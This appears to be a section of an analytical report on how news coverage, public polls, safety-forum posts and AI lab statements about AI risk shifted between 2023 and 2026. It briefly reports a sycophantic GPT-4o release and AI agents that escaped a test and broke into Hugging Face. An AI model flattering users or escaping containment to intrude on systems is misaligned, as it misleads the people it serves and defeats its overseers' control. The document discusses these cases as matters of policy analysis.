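The amount of coverage changed much more than its tone. The sites went from 132 articles a month to 842. Combined with the share of articles that had a danger frame, this implies that the number of such articles rose from about 300 in the first six months to about 2,260 in the second. If only the share had changed, the number would have risen by less than a fifth. Part of the rise in the share may also be due to how the researchers counted, because the average article mentioned AI 11.8 times after the release, up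 from 8.8, and so had more chances to include a danger frame.

Much of the new alarm concerned particular uses of AI, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. Vague threats from "AI" in general also roughly doubled as a share of the sentences that people read. Ryazanov and colleagues did not try to prove that ChatGPT caused these changes, and it would be hard to do so because their second period ran to 31 May 2023 and included GPT-4's release, the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google. Warnings roughly tripled as a share of frames, and some of the people giving them ran AI labs.

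To study who was making the arguments in Sweden, Bruinsma and colleagues read 74 opinion pieces about AI from leading newspapers, published up to October 2023, and sorted them by main argument. Of these, 31 dealt with short-term risks such as biased facial recognition, 11 with hypothetical or existential risks, and 32 did not argue about risk. Both kinds of risk article became more common from January 2023, but those about short-term risks increased more.

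Academics wrote 31 of the Swedish pieces and politicians wrote 14. None of the politicians or academic computer scientists wrote mainly about long-term risk. The sample is small enough for one person to affect the results, and a single mathematician wrote four of the pieces. Still, discussion of extinction clearly did not crowd out all other topics in these newspapers, even in the year when the pause letter and the extinction statement made headlines around the world.

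### What the public feared

In September 2026 several polls found that most Americans feared AI might destroy humanity. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported one such result on 16 September, four days after Amodei called for a slowdown. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) placed the concern "in the wake of warnings from industry figures". In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) similarly treated a Politico poll as evidence that the public believed what AI leaders had been telling it. By 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival.

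These polls used different questions, so the rise from 63% to 73% does not show a trend. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* offers a better comparison over time. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity. In September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, in a poll taken from 18 to 21 September. Warnings from lab leaders cannot fully explain this gap, because conservatives could hear them too. Party loyalty probably contributed, since Trump had called the danger a hoax while Bernie Sanders was writing a bill to pause AI development. The gap is roughly what agenda-setting would predict,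 because news coverage can get everyone to think about a danger without getting them to agree on how bad it is.

In the Quinnipiac poll, Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they worried about jobs.

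Question wording can change such results considerably. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for this reason. In one by the Pew Research Center, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, while 37% chose a middle answer. All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones.

Ten months before the September polls, some campaigners had given up on extinction as a message. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argued that warnings about it had not led to lasting public action. The researchers thought people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect extinction with their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommended talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. The huge audience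 for Coxon's resignation posts in September 2026 shows that a warning of extinction can attract attention. But the paper was about lasting action, and a few weeks of polls cannot show whether people will still be worried a year later.

### What safety researchers wrote about

People who already worried about AGI changed their focus too. LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded, has been one of their main meeting places for more than a decade. Researchers analysed 884 of its posts on AI risk and alignment from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release.

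The researchers first read a small number of posts closely and found two styles. "Abstract" posts reasoned about future machines, such as a superintelligence that turns all matter into paperclips. "Tangible" posts discussed what people could do with current models, such as writing malware or getting bomb-making instructions. The researchers then wrote 32 example sentences for each style and used a language model to measure how closely each post resembled them. On a sample of 40 posts, this method matched the agreed human judgement 85% of the time. The human readers agreed with one another about 80% of the time.

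The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% in the year before ChatGPT to 39.5% in the year after. A similar but weaker change followed GPT-4's release in March 2023. Abstract posts were still the majority, and their number also grew if the forum published at least a fifth more posts on these subjects in the second year.

One of the example sentences for the tangible style named ChatGPT. A post may therefore have scored as more tangible just because it used the name, which hardly anyone could have done before the release. This could have exaggerated the change.

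The researchers concluded that the forum had not split into rival camps, since by their count 94% of its authors had written at least one post in each style. That figure is hard to accept because the forum's 454 authors had written about 900 posts, or two each on average, and anyone who wrote only one could not have used both styles. When the researchers counted only the posts they could classify most confidently, the overlap fell to 2.3%. Their more convincing evidence is that human readers struggled to sort many posts because the posts often discussed both kinds of risk.

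This change was also narrower than a move from AGI safety to product concerns. A model that helps someone build a bomb is a present danger, but that danger has little to do with whether a chatbot is polite, accurate or politically neutral. OpenAI made a similar move in December 2023, when its Preparedness team began testing whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks. The forum and OpenAI may both have changed focus because they now had capable models to test.

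### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Some critics think that attention to extinction comes at the expense of people AI is already hurting. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study published in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, noted that stories about superintelligence might distract from more pressing issues. In February 2023 Moa Johansson, one of the researchers in the Swedish study, co-wrote an opinion piece whose title means roughly "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". A colleague classified the piece for the study. Nature's editors made a similar criticism that June, after the extinction statement. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to their editorial, quotes them as writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

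Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes a stronger accusation on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, which reports on automated decision-making. He compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met at a New York hotel in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives have found a new way to draw attention away from current harm, by talking about dangers that may never arrive, and that even the nuclear industry never tried to defend itself by exaggerating the danger of its reactors.

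Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the timing. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. Musk and others then signed the pause letter, though none of the executives who signed it followed it. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, was repeating the words of the extinction statement and praising voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to water down much of the Act. He thinks the executives probably noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it, and he does not think they planned this together.

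Part of this argument is persuasive. Musk did start an AI company months after calling for a pause, and the regulator that OpenAI's leaders proposed in May 2023 would have left most of the industry alone. But the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind refused to sign the pause letter, so the letter is poor evidence of their strategy. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024, almost a year after the extinction statement.

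*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) explains how talk of extinction could benefit an AI company, whether or not the company intended it. Such talk makes the company's product sound powerful, which helps it attract investors and staff. It can also make executives look like the only people who understand the danger, and steer regulators away from copyright and surveillance. News organisations gain too, because dramatic stories attract readers. An academic who sincerely warns about extinction may help a company's marketing without meaning to.

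In the two years after ChatGPT's release, though, most leaders of the largest technology companies played down the risk of extinction, which is hard to explain if warning about it was such good marketing. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose company gained more than any other from the boom, compared AI to a microwave oven. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon had dismissed the fear years earlier, and Bezos did so again in 2023. Musk was the only head of a very large technology company who regularly warned about extinction. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules on powerful models.

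That record is strong evidence against an industry-wide plan. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, because a young lab has a greater need than Microsoft to persuade investors that its technology will be enormously powerful. But their leaders were warning about AI before they had much to sell, as Altman did in his 2015 blog posts.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

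The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines and short introductions about existential risks, another read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much impact they would have. Participants rated all three only in the third experiment.

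The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not lower ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, and in the first experiment they raised those ratings by 0.18. Every group in the third experiment rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so, but rated the impact of the two about equally.

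One result did match what the critics would expect. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference came very close to the usual standard of statistical significance, even after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. But in the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. The published figures imply that the effect in that experiment plausibly lies between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction is unlikely, though a small one is still possible.

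In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. Search data from 2023 is consistent with this. After that spring's warnings of extinction, people in the United States and elsewhere searched for "algorithmic bias", and for several well-known critics of present harms, about as often as before or more often. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because searches can rise for many reasons.

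### Legislators and budgets

A survey cannot settle whether extinction risk draws attention away from other risks in a parliament or a company. A respondent can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a committee with time for one hearing has to choose a subject, and a lab cannot give the same chips to two teams. The participants also answered after reading a few headlines, while a legislator may spend months hearing from lobbyists who want to discuss one danger and avoid another.

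The policy record of late 2023 is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk concerned catastrophic dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other bodies were already dealing with those subjects. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords said fears about existential risk were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

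Foundations continued to fund groups that work on present harms after the extinction statement. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on such problems.

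These figures cover only a few organisations, and foundations may have decided on the August grants before the extinction statement. They might also have given more if nobody had been talking about extinction. But the most obvious explanation is that ChatGPT made AI as a whole more important to funders, so both causes could grow. The theory of a fixed stock of attention leaves out this possibility.

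Competition for resources is easier to see inside a lab. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly didn't get enough computing power, so the competition there hurt work on AGI safety, the opposite of what one would expect from Kayser-Bril's argument.

### Four possible drivers

Public attention could have changed what labs stressed, but so could their desire for revenue, pressure from governments, and what they learned from their own models' failures. The timing of the main changes is some evidence of which of these mattered.

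| When | Change in emphasis | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | OpenAI promises a more neutral ChatGPT | A widely shared complaint about a poem |
| March to May 2023 | Labs warn of catastrophe and extinction | ChatGPT's popularity, GPT-4 and the pause letter |
| February to May 2025 | OpenAI stresses open discussion, and Altman opposes prior approval | Trump's return to office |
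| May 2025 | OpenAI makes sycophancy a reason to block a release | The flattering version of GPT-4o |
| October and November 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic publish neutrality scores | Trump's order on "woke" AI and Sacks's attack on Anthropic |
| June to September 2026 | Amodei asks for compulsory tests, then a slowdown | Claude Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face break-in |

Public attention best explains the first change, because Altman responded to the complaint on the same day and no law or federal contract required him to. It explains the 2026 warnings less well, because Amodei was asking for mandatory tests months before Coxon's posts drew a huge audience.

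The labs' research followed public attention even less closely than their statements did. People worried about chatbots' effects on teenagers and lonely adults, but the companies had published very little research on such effects by early 2025. Writing a blog post about a public complaint is much quicker than hiring a team and running a study.

It is harder to use timing to test whether the need for revenue shaped what the labs said, because that need never went away. It should have led them to talk more about useful products and less about extinction as they grew, and for a while it did. In late 2023 Altman said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, the only drawback he named was upheaval in the job market. A month later Amodei published a long essay about how good a future with AI could be, partly to counter his reputation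 as a pessimist. But both men went back to warning about catastrophe in 2026, when their companies had far more customers to lose. Some critics attribute the renewed warnings to the labs' need for investors. If commercial motives can explain both playing down catastrophe and warning about it, the timing of either is weak evidence for those motives.

Government pressure fits the changes of 2025 better. Altman's argument to the Senate about China and Amodei's reply to Sacks both suited the officials they addressed. But the pressure seems to have affected Anthropic's publicity for its neutrality more than the work itself. The labs also would not go along with the government on everything. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, and in September both chief executives called for restraint while Trump was calling the danger a hoax.

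Evidence from the labs' own models best explains the most specific changes. OpenAI changed its release rules within days of withdrawing a sycophantic model, and Amodei pointed to a particular model or incident each time he asked for stronger measures. Some of this evidence came from outside ordinary product use, as when agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. It includes customer complaints and anything else that showed a lab its models could do something the lab had not wanted or expected.

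The warnings of spring 2023 are the hardest to attribute to a single cause. Within a few months, ChatGPT's success brought in money, made officials take notice and gave millions of people a chance to find its faults. GPT-4 also gave researchers a reason to expect powerful AI sooner. When Anthropic explained why it was publishing its views, it mentioned growing public awareness, but it also described rapid technical progress. Nobody outside the labs can tell how much each of these contributed.

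The flattering version of GPT-4o makes it a little easier to separate two of the drivers. OpenAI had known about the risk of sycophancy for at least two years, but it took a public failure to make the company test for it before a release. That failure threatened both OpenAI's revenue and its reputation, so even this case doesn't show which of the two the company was trying to protect.
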